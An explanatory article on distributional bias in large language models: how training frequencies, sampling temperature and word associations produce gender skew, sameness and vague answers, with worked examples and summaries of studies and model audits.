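# Distributional biases in large language models and how they produce generic or vague answers

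## What is a distributional bias, and when is it a fault?

A distributional bias is a skew in a language model's output that can be seen only by comparing many answers. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learn from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and their answers reflect the frequencies in that text. A model asked for one story about a nurse will probably make the nurse a woman, and nothing is wrong with that story. But if the nurse is a woman in all of a hundred stories, something may be wrong with the model's output as a whole.

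*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the model Gopher, defines distributional biases as those that are "not apparent in a single sample, but emerge over many samples". In its example, the sentence "The woman is a nurse" is unobjectionable on its own, but a model that disproportionately associates women with certain occupations can do harm. The bias need not follow a familiar prejudice. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that language models wrote negative text more often about accountants than about bakers, based on a thousand samples for each occupation.

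### How a model arrives at its words

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (32,000 of them for Gopher). From the text so far, the model computes how likely each token on the list is to come next. Software then samples, or draws, one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A story about a nurse takes a few hundred draws, and a single early "she" or "he" may settle the nurse's gender for the rest.

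The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing, and at each position they penalise it more the less probability it gave to the token that came next. If "she" comes next in 90% of the passages about nurses, the average penalty is lowest for a model that gives "she" exactly 90%. Pretraining therefore pushes the model only to match the frequencies in its data. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) similarly defines a language model by the goal of approximating a distribution over texts as accurately as possible. Rae and colleagues therefore expected models trained this way to reflect the biases in their data.

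Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. If it is given a question, it may well write more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and the training shifts probability towards the kind of answer they preferred. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict these judgements, then rewards answers that it scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the compared answers, without a separate model. Some developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with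 checkable answers, such as mathematics. Olmo 3 is useful for research because its developers released versions from after pretraining, SFT, DPO and the last round of reinforcement learning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses these versions to look for the stage at which a bias entered.

Temperature, a setting applied after training, controls how closely sampling follows the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. At any other temperature T, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

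### The nurse, worked through

Suppose a nurse in the training text is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time, the model has learned this perfectly, and the first pronoun it generates determines the nurse's gender. The odds are then 9 to 1 in favor of "she", and sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T.

| Temperature | Odds of "she" to "he" | Women expected among 100 nurses | Chance that two nurses have the same gender |
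|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | about 99 | about 98% |
| near 0 (greedy) | always "she" | 100 | 100% |

The third column measures how far the model leans towards one group, and the fourth measures how similar its answers are. Both rise as the temperature falls. Greedy decoding produces ten fewer men than sampling at temperature 1, although the model is the same. Greedy decoding can therefore hide the variation that bias researchers want to see. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as a reason for sampling at 0.7.

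The effect in the table may be harder to see in full stories, which involve more than choosing one pronoun. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories about people in 60 occupations, and greedy decoding raised the share of women among the protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. An average over occupations can hide the effect, so this small change doesn't necessarily contradict the table. Suppose the protagonists are 90% women in one occupation and 30% in another. If greedy decoding pushes each to its extreme, the first becomes all women and the second has none, but the average only falls from 60% to 50%.

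Other results are mixed. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports disproportionately high bias ratios under greedy decoding in GPT-2, a much older model, though from a single completion per prompt. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of an earlier OLMo model at temperatures of 1 and 0.7, and with two settings that cut off unlikely tokens, but not with greedy decoding. The sampling setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. The table's bottom row is correct to show sameness, since greedy decoding returns the same text every time. But a modest change of temperature may hardly affect how a real model treats women and men, and the size of that effect has to be measured.

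### Group skew, sameness and vagueness

People complain that chatbots are "generic", and the word covers at least three different complaints.

Group skew is a systematic difference in how a model portrays different groups of people or in the roles it assigns them. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a love story about a nurse. By default, the model wrote about a female nurse in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex. Sometimes, even after an opening with "nurse and his partner", the model wrote a convoluted story in which the nurse turned out to be the woman.

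Sameness is low variety across answers to one prompt, or across the answers of several models. Vo and colleagues asked the SFT version of Olmo 3 thirty times to choose a random popular butterfly, at temperature 0.6, and it answered "Monarch" every time. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of samples. Such extreme concentration is called mode collapse. Vo and colleagues also call the repetition a bias, although favoring the Monarch doesn't harm any group of people.

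A single answer is vague when it contains little information. For example, if someone asks how to stop a sourdough loaf from collapsing, a vague answer would be that results depend on many factors and that it helps to experiment and be patient, which is equally true of growing tomatoes or looking for a job.

Repetition and vagueness can easily occur separately. A model might answer every request for a nurse story with the same one, in which Maria, on the night shift in a flooded hospital in Hull, finds her own photograph in a dead man's coat. Its answers are repetitive, but the story is very specific. Another model might give a hundred different replies to "Should I change careers?", one about timing, one about talking to people you trust, one about listening to yourself, with nothing in any of them about the asker or the career. This second model would score high for variety on a count of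 distinct words. Rios-Sialer makes the related point that outputs with a broad vocabulary can convey essentially the same meaning, so anyone who reports "variety" has to specify what varies.

Group skew can occur with either fault or with neither. A thousand stories can be vivid and entirely different from one another and still contain 950 female nurses. Fixing one effect may also leave the others unchanged. If a coin toss decides whether the nurse in Hull is Maria or Mario, the gender skew disappears, but the story still includes the photograph in the coat.

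Strictly speaking, vagueness falls outside Gopher's definition, because a reader can spot it in a single answer. It belongs with the other two because it can have the same cause. A model that tends to produce likely continuations may therefore produce phrases that fit almost any context.

### When variety is the wrong thing to want

Whether variety is good depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compares the questions "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and "Name one Spanish-speaking country." The first has one right answer, which a model should give every time. The second has many, and a model that always gives the same one is at least a little odd. The paper sorts tasks into eight kinds along these lines, from questions with a single correct answer through random choices and problem-solving to creative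 writing and advice. For a mathematics problem, the method may vary but the answer should not. For a joke, almost everything should vary, and a model that always tells a knock-knock joke has failed. Jain and colleagues also warn that a crude push for variety on a history question can lead a model to misrepresent what happened.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) offers a more general scheme, which places outputs on a line from uniform to varied and judges them by the purpose of the task. When the aim is factual correctness, variation means error, and Dhingra includes hallucination (plausible but false statements) in this category. When the aim is usefulness to the user, as in brainstorming or fiction, users usually want variation. When the aim is fair representation, uniformity is a fault because a model that converges on the majority leaves out everyone else. When the aim is safety,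 the model should respond uniformly, for example by refusing to help build a weapon however the request is phrased.

One question can involve several of these aims. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The answer should always give the same facts, such as which drugs interact, and should be just as consistent on safety, never including a dangerous dose. But a patient in severe pain wants to hear about the range of treatments, including medicines and therapy, so that part of the answer should vary. A single score for the "diversity" of a model's replies to this question would be close to meaningless, because it would combine the parts that should stay the same with the part that should vary.

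A vague answer can easily satisfy two of the three demands. "Pain is complex, and a doctor can help you find what works for you" contains no false statement and no dangerous dose, but it is nearly useless. Dhingra's scale from uniform to varied doesn't capture this fault, because the fault lies within a single answer.

The line also doesn't specify whether the variety should be within each reply or between replies to different people. A model can list six treatments in one reply and repeat that list to everyone, or it can give different people different suggestions. Dhingra notes that current models lean towards the first. That is probably right for a pain patient, but if thirty students in a class ask for essay topics and all get the same list of six, they are likely to write about only those six topics.

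Fair representation is closely related to the pain example, though it is not one of the three demands there. Dhingra points out elsewhere that leaving a patient's age and race out of medical material can avoid a stereotype but also make a diagnosis less accurate. The framework reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them, and Dhingra does not claim that it does.

### Compared with what?

*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) defines distributional bias as the difference between the distribution a model produces and a target distribution. Without a target, we can measure how often a model gives an answer, but not whether that frequency is biased. The target could be the training text, the real world, a human baseline (what people produce from the same prompts) or an ideal.

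In the nurse example, the imaginary model at temperature 1 makes 90% of nurses women, which matches its training text exactly. According to USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?*, about 87% of American registered nurses were women in 2025, so the model is three points off the real world. It is 40 points off an even split. The greedy setting makes every nurse a woman, which is 10 points off the training text, 13 off the real world and 50 off an even split. It could match only a human baseline, and only if people who wrote nurse stories also made every nurse a woman.

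Which of two real models looks more biased can depend on what they are compared with. Thaler and colleagues counted how often women appeared with 220 occupations in OLMo's training text. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer in the text than in US labour statistics. The base model followed the text's pattern closely and exaggerated it slightly. After SFT and preference training, the model moved away from that pattern and gave women a larger share of most occupations. The base model is therefore better if the goal is to copy the text faithfully, but worse if the goal is an even split, since it was 35 points from even on average across occupations, compared with 21 after SFT and 25 after preference training.

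Jiang and colleagues compared the gender shares in several models' output with labour statistics and with an even split. For British occupations, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's shares differed from the real ones by 13 points on average and from an even split by 31. Its output was closer to the real shares, but the errors tended to exaggerate the real imbalance. Women are 21% of American software developers but made up 8% of those the models produced without special instructions. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models assigned stereotypically female occupations to women even more often than labour statistics would predict, with no parallel pattern for men.

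The right distribution to compare a model's output with depends on what the output is for. Comparing it with the training text shows whether the model or its sampling introduced a bias, but a model that matches skewed text is still skewed. Real-world frequencies are the right target when people will rely on the numbers, as in medical diagnostics, an example given by Jiang and colleagues. An even split may suit a schoolbook. For complaints that answers are too similar, the fairest comparison is with many people who each answer once, because a chatbot answering thirty users takes the place of thirty different people. One person asked to name a butterfly thirty times would get bored and vary their answers for that reason alone.

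For some uses, even the true figure is the wrong target. Rae and colleagues distinguish harm to how a group appears from harm to what its members receive, such as jobs. A writing assistant for novelists that makes 87% of its nurses women is realistic, but a hiring tool that reserved 87% of its nursing interviews for women would discriminate against men, even though it would match the workforce just as well.

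## How do word frequencies in training text become associations in a model?

A language model learns which words go together from plain text, not from a list supplied by its developers. A small invented example can show how.

### Counting words that appear together

Suppose a training corpus has 1,000 sentences. "Nurse" appears in 20 of them, "she" in 100 and "he" in 300, and no sentence contains both pronouns. We could simply count how often "nurse" shares a sentence with each pronoun, but a common word like "he" turns up alongside almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) therefore compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

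PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of sentences that contain both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares that contain each word. If the words occur independently, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. With logarithms to base 2, each one-point increase in PMI means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

| Word | Sentences with the word | Shared with "nurse" | Expected by chance | PMI with "nurse" |
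|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | 50 | 10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| she | 100 | 12 | 2 | 2.6 |
| theatre | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| he | 300 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

For "she", the calculation is 0.012 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 6, and the base-2 logarithm of 6 is about 2.6. PMI is unreliable for rare pairs. If we deleted the only sentence that contains both "nurse" and "theatre", their PMI would drop from zero to minus infinity. Researchers often use positive PMI instead, which replaces every negative value with zero.

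A model generates text using a slightly different quantity from PMI, the probability of one word given another. This equals the first word's overall frequency multiplied by the ratio inside the PMI formula. "She" has an overall frequency of 10% and a ratio of 6, so it appears in 60% of the nurse sentences. "He" has a frequency of 30% and a ratio of 0.5, so it appears in 15%. Of the nurse sentences with either pronoun, 80% therefore have "she".

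Suppose "baker" also appears in 20 sentences, six of them with "he" and two with "she". Chance would produce the same counts, so the PMI is zero for both pronouns. But a model that has learned the corpus perfectly will still choose "he" over "she" for a baker three times out of four, because "he" is three times as common overall. A model's output can therefore lean towards men without any link between men and the particular job. PMI does not measure this second kind of skew, which matters in real models.

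### Why training copies the frequencies

Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text because of how the penalty is calculated. For each word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word, and the average penalty is called the cross-entropy. In the nurse sentences with a pronoun, where 80% have "she", a model that gives "she" a probability of q pays on average

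−0.8 × log q − 0.2 × log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.72 bits at q = 80%. It rises to 1 bit at q = 50%, where the model favours neither option, and to 1.34 bits at q = 99%, where the model exaggerates the stereotype. The minimum is at exactly 80%, so pretraining penalises a model for being either less or more skewed than its text.

In a real model, the probabilities depend on the whole preceding passage, not just one word. If the nurse has just trimmed his beard, "he" becomes far more likely. The overall frequency has the most influence when the passage contains no clue to the nurse's gender, as when the user asks only for a story about a nurse.

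The penalty doesn't depend on why a word is frequent. In *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, the linguist Philip Resnik illustrates this with three statements: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. The third also happens to be true, but using it to guess which well-dressed guest at a party is a nurse would cause offence. All three produce the same sort of pattern in text. In the invented corpus, "hospital" and "she" both have a high PMI with "nurse", and PMI alone can't be used to tell that only "hospital" is related to the word's meaning.

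### Word embeddings and the first bias test

Researchers first studied these associations closely in word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. GloVe, a popular method, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then adjusts the vectors until the product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. The constants can account for how common each word is, so the vectors represent something similar to PMI. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) measured bias in 2,000 random sets of words, once with GloVe vectors and once with positive PMI. The PMI scores accounted for about 73% of the variation in the GloVe scores.

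Vectors also record indirect links. A vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Few texts mention both, but "outnumbered" is common in texts about either, which is enough to connect them. Large language models form much longer chains of such links, and Resnik attributes much of the models' power to these chains.

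In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks word embeddings for biases that psychologists had found in people. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. If someone sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, psychologists infer that the person prefers flowers. WEAT replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity of two words' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when at right angles.

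The test needs two sets of target words, such as science words S and arts words T, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words A and female words B. For each target word w, it computes how much closer w is to the male words:

g(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is then

(average g over S − average g over T) / standard deviation of g over all the target words

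Suppose g is 0.10 for "algebra", 0.06 for "geometry", −0.08 for "poetry" and −0.04 for "sculpture". The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is 0.084, and the effect size is about 1.7. If all four values were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.7. A large WEAT effect size therefore shows that the two sets separate cleanly, but not that the association is strong.

Embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced human biases. According to Brunet and colleagues' summary of the results, female words were closer to family and the arts than to careers and mathematics, while male words were closer to careers and mathematics. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used one method to recover harmless preferences (such as flowers over insects), prejudices about race and gender, and facts (such as which jobs women hold), and concluded that text carries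 imprints of all three.

The results can depend heavily on which words represent a group. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, argue that WEAT mixes what people openly say about a group with what they reveal indirectly. They separated sentences that name a group from sentences that mention typical members, such as people with names common in that group, and scored how positive each sentence was. In English Wikipedia, sentences naming the groups were more positive about African Americans than European Americans, while sentences with typical names were more positive about European Americans. It is debatable whether the second kind of sentence reveals anyone's unconscious attitudes, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any bias score based on a single list of words.

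### Which documents does the bias come from?

Brunet and colleagues estimated how deleting any one article from the training text would change an embedding's bias. Retraining without each article in turn would take too much computation, so they calculated the effect from how much the article's word pairs influence the trained vectors. They applied the method to Simple English Wikipedia and to twenty years of *New York Times* articles.

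To check the estimates, they deleted groups of articles and retrained. The predictions were almost perfectly correlated with the actual changes. Most articles had almost no effect, but a few had a large one. Deleting 0.07% of the *Times* articles reversed the link between men and science. Deleting the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, also reduced the bias in word2vec, another embedding method, from an effect size of 1.35 to 0.11. The embedding's score on a standard test of word analogies did not change significantly.

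Many of these articles are what one would expect. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the bias, as did a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. An article on the glass ceiling in astronomy weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so counting direct co-occurrences misses them. On the Wikipedia corpus, deleting the ten articles that positive PMI ranked as most biased reduced the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the new method's top ten.

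The effect that Brunet and colleagues traced to a few hundred *Times* articles is probably due in part to the sensitivity of the test, WEAT, so it doesn't show that the newspaper's prejudice comes from those articles. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector is based on few examples, so a handful of deletions can move it a long way, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. Brunet and colleagues point out this weakness themselves.

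### Changing the text and training again

An embedding has one fixed vector per word, whereas a large language model computes a new representation of each word in each context. To test whether co-occurrence also causes bias in large language models, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited the pretraining text of OLMo 2, whose developers released the data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. They took a saved copy, changed some of the documents that came next, and continued training in the original order. They compared the result with a copy retrained on the unedited text. Because even identical runs gave slightly different models, they repeated each run several times.

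For gender, they used WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. They selected the pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Then they found the training documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs and swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns, whether or not those pronouns referred to the person with that job. The swaps affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens.

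The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank for both male and female stereotypes, in both the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. The smaller model started out more biased and improved more. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Biderman and colleagues, who swapped pronouns late in the training of a different family of models.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, because only the pronouns differed between the edited and unedited text. But it doesn't show which kind of association the model had learned. Changing "he" to "she" near "developer" weakens the link between men and developers, and also makes "he" rarer overall. As the baker example shows, either could change the model's choice. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents that mention none of these professions would help separate the two effects.

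Nadkarni and colleagues also tested factual knowledge. They chose facts that the model had just learned, such as a country's capital, and replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both halves of the fact (here, the country and the capital). Accuracy on those facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the documents in that stretch. In the reverse test, moving documents with both halves earlier in training helped the model learn the facts sooner, but not all of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either test, so the edits had not simply damaged the model.

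Shared mentions therefore contribute to learning but don't explain all of it. The model may have retained information from earlier documents, or combined documents that each mention only half of the fact. The counts are also a crude guide to what documents contain, since a page can mention France and Paris without identifying Paris as the capital. All the edits covered a short stretch early in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain in a finished model.

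### Where outputs depart from the counts

If word counts alone determined a model's associations, we could predict those associations from its training text. Thaler and colleagues came close to this with OLMo's base model, which followed the gender pattern of its training text across 220 occupations. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar match in how text and models associate gender with 62 kinds of places, from kitchens to industrial parks. They counted how often each place shared a sentence with male and female words in C4, a large collection of web pages, and corrected for how common the gendered words were. They also asked six models, released between 2022 and 2024, whether men or women were more likely to be in each place.

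The gender associations in C4 partly match those in the models. In C4, female words appeared disproportionately with private places, while male words dominated in public places and those with a masculine image. Most of the models also linked kitchens with women and garages with men, as did two reward models, which predict human judgements for use in preference training. But only one of the six models, Phi-3, linked women with private places and men with public places overall. The base version of Llama 3 8B leaned towards men in every place, and some places shifted towards women only after post-training.

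Su and colleagues don't claim that the web text caused the models' answers, and C4 is not the full training data of all six models. They claim that the models amplify real differences. For example, about a third of US nursing home residents are men, but on average the models gave "men" a probability of only 2.2%. This result is hard to interpret because of the question they used. A perfectly informed person asked whether men or women are more likely to be in a nursing home would say "women" every time, because women are the majority, so a probability close to 100% for "women" is correct and doesn't show exaggeration. A better test would ask the models for many stories set in nursing homes and count how many residents are men and how many are women.

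Speech translation allows a more detailed comparison because the training data is small enough to count word by word. The English words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires "diventato" for a man and "diventata" for a woman. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. They counted the masculine and feminine forms of each word in the training data and found that the masculine form accounted for about 70% on average.

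When Conti and colleagues' main model produced a feminine form, that form was less common than the masculine one 88% of the time in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian. A model that copied the more common form of each word would rarely do this. The main model's masculine forms were usually the more common ones, but any general lean towards the masculine would produce the same result. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model had learned that masculine forms are more common in general, and had not memorised the relative frequency of each word's two forms.

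The word counts alone don't prove this, because the model also receives the speaker's voice. A model that has learned the frequency of every word can still choose "diventata", however rare it is, when the speaker sounds like a woman. Conti and colleagues therefore blanked out the sound to test only the part of the model that writes the translation. Its average preference for masculine forms was 74% to 81%, depending on the language, compared with a masculine share of 68% to 71% in the training data. In one example, "diventato" had a training share of 57%, but the preference for it without sound was 85%. With the woman's voice restored, the model gave the feminine form a probability of 99%.

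So this model exaggerated the skew in its text, even though cross-entropy penalises exaggeration. This may be because it had never trained without sound, so training hadn't fitted its probabilities in that condition to the text. A second type of model, tested the same way, gave masculine forms only 63% to 64%, slightly less than their share of the data. The study covered only two types of model and 309 to 453 gendered words per language, too few to establish that exaggeration is typical. But it does show that a word's count in the training text can be a poor guide to how a model will use it.

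### Is harmful bias unavoidable?

Resnik argues that bias is unavoidable in any large language model built in the present way. People's writing reflects their prejudices as well as their grammar and general knowledge. Training does not separate these, so the model learns them all, with many indirect links between them. Preference training can counteract the prejudice, but developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, because otherwise it may lose its abilities or produce gibberish that happens to score well. The preference judgements also come from a relatively small group of people, whose own biases enter the model, and social norms keep changing. Resnik compares the effort to squeezing a balloon, because bias reduced in one place appears in another.

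A model that learns to match prejudiced text in pretraining will produce prejudiced output. But the text also contains evidence that can help the model tell a prejudice from a definition. For example, writers mention male nurses without explanation, but almost never write about a nurse who has never had anything to do with healthcare. People also write at length about which assumptions are insulting. To predict text well, a model has to learn these patterns too.

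Resnik discusses a version of this objection and acknowledges that he has no proof that models lack the distinction. He replies that asking a model about the distinction isn't enough to show that the model has it. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans favorably when asked about them directly, but still showed prejudice against text written in an African American dialect. This is a fair reason not to rely on a model's answers to direct questions. But it doesn't show that models lack the distinction, and Resnik's argument would have to show that to establish that every later correction must fail.

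However, a model that can recognise a prejudice can still act on it. Pretraining rewards "she" after "nurse" in the same proportion whether or not the model can recognise the prejudice. That ability may allow a later correction to work, but it doesn't make the base model any fairer.

In speech translation without sound, the main model of Conti and colleagues leaned more strongly towards the masculine than the second type did. But with sound it chose the correct gender for women 77% to 81% of the time, compared with 39% to 50% for the second type, because it made better use of the voice. The model with the stronger internal skew was thus more accurate for women. This fits Resnik's general definition of bias as the degree to which an output depends on what the model was already inclined to produce rather than on the input. The definition is less helpful for a request for a story about a nurse,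 which contains no evidence about gender.

Resnik also assumes that developers pretrain on a huge, largely unselected sample of human text, and he accepts that his conclusion could change if they chose the text more carefully. *Rewriting History* is a small test of that possibility. Nadkarni and colleagues kept the same training objective, changed fewer than 1% of the tokens, and got a less biased model, at least on the sentences they selected and at that early stage of training.

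## How do models portray different groups of people?

A model may have learned from its training text that nurses are usually women, but we can't infer from this what it will write when asked for a nurse's reference letter. Researchers measure bias in how models portray groups in several ways. Some methods are based on the model's probabilities and others on the text that users read, and the same model can look biased by one method and fair by another.

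### Gopher and the word "was"

The simplest method is to give a model an unfinished sentence and compare how likely different words are to come next. Rae and colleagues used "The nurse was a", varying the occupation, and compared the total probability of male words with that of female words. They tested Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and smaller models trained on the same text.

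They found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its bias. But the bias score changed when they replaced "was" with "is", and it was much lower when they counted only "male" and "female" instead of a long list of gendered words. With a score this sensitive to wording, a small trend with size could easily go unnoticed.

In Winogender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias, larger models were more accurate, but accuracy stayed considerably lower on sentences whose right answer went against the stereotype for the job. In another test, the models continued phrases such as "The Muslim person could", and a separate program rated each continuation from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Some groups had notably lower average scores, with no clear trend by model size.

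Template probabilities are easy to collect, but they cover only the next word or two of a sentence that hardly anyone would write. A model that continues "The plumber was a" with "male" might still write many stories about women plumbers.

### Questions with no answer, and free text

Other tests, such as the BBQ question set that Parrish and colleagues released in 2022, check whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it lacks evidence. A question in this style might say that a man and a woman have just taken a maths exam, then ask which of them failed. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A companion version adds the missing fact, so a model can't do well by always declining to answer.

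Models can learn to recognise questions that test for bias, so a good score may not carry over to other tasks. Lin and Li (2025) argue in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of bias tests, that developers' safeguards have produced excellent results on explicit tests while subtler bias remains. For example, a model may reject the idea that men make better leaders but still prefer men when it chooses candidates for a leadership job. A model asked to write a story about a nurse also can't answer "not enough information", because it has to invent a character.

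Researchers can instead score what the model writes freely. Sentiment ratings, such as those in the Gopher tests, do this but miss flattering stereotypes. Lin and Li reprint two generated reference letters for 22-year-old students at the same university. Kelly's letter praises her interpersonal skills and calls her a pleasure to work with, while Joseph's calls him a natural leader. Both letters are glowing, so their sentiment scores would barely differ, but an employer looking for a manager might prefer Joseph.

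Counting who appears in stories has a similar weakness. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) studied stories from five models and found that minority characters became far more common when the prompt added a subordinate role, such as a struggling student beside a star student. In a simple head count, this would look like better representation, so the paper divides a group's share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones. For Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories, the ratio was about 1,300, which means they almost never had the dominant role. With a denominator that close to zero, a few stories can change the ratio enormously, so it is good evidence of a strong skew but a poor estimate of its size.

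### Ten models, opposite biases

In September 2026, Bolzoni and Capraro published *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, an audit of ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They ran two tests. In the first, each model read a sentence in a child's style, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and proposed a name, age and gender for the writer. Each model saw 20 feminine and 20 masculine sentences, ten times each. In the second, each model rated its agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model rated each version 50 times.

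The table shows seven of the models. The percentages count a non-binary writer as half.

| Model | Feminine sentences given to a boy | Masculine sentences given to a girl | Abuse of a woman acceptable (1–7) | Abuse of a man acceptable (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31.5% | 3.8% | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 7.00 |
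| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 4.79 | 5.06 |

In the first test, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen often imagined a boy as the writer of a feminine sentence but almost never a girl as the writer of a masculine one. Mistral and Claude Sonnet did the opposite, although Claude Sonnet's result was not statistically significant without the three sentence pairs that stated the writer's gender. The other five models showed no significant difference between the two directions, but the test measures only asymmetry, so they could still follow stereotypes. GPT-5.5, for example, did so about nine times in ten for both kinds of sentence.

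The models agreed more in the second test. None rated violence against a woman as more acceptable than the same violence against a man, though the size of the gap varied greatly. The averages probably understate the difference because they leave out refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. Experiments with people have found a similar tendency to protect women from harm, so the models may have learned it from human text, though the audit can't confirm this.

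DeepSeek had one of the clearest gender differences in the first test and none in the second, where it strongly agreed with every kind of violence. A single test therefore can't establish whether a model is biased. Bolzoni and Capraro also cite recent work by Kumar and colleagues in which small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed the link between a model's answers and gender stereotypes. Gopher's developers had the same problem with "was" and "is" five years earlier.

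### Measuring models against people

The audit of ten models shows how they differ, but not whether any stereotypes more than people do. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, addressed this with a standard personality questionnaire of 100 statements. They told six models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and had the models rate the candidate on every statement. Each model did this 400 times per sex in each of four languages (English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese).

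The study focused on Emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. It measured the gender gap as Cohen's d, the difference between women's and men's average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. When people in 48 countries described themselves, the gap ranged from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The models' gaps ranged from 0.06 (HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, in English) to 2.04 (Claude Opus 4.5 in Korean). In English, the gap was 1.49 for Claude and 1.76 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.98 among Americans. The gaps for the three models developed mainly for East Asian languages were mostly smaller than those in every human population.

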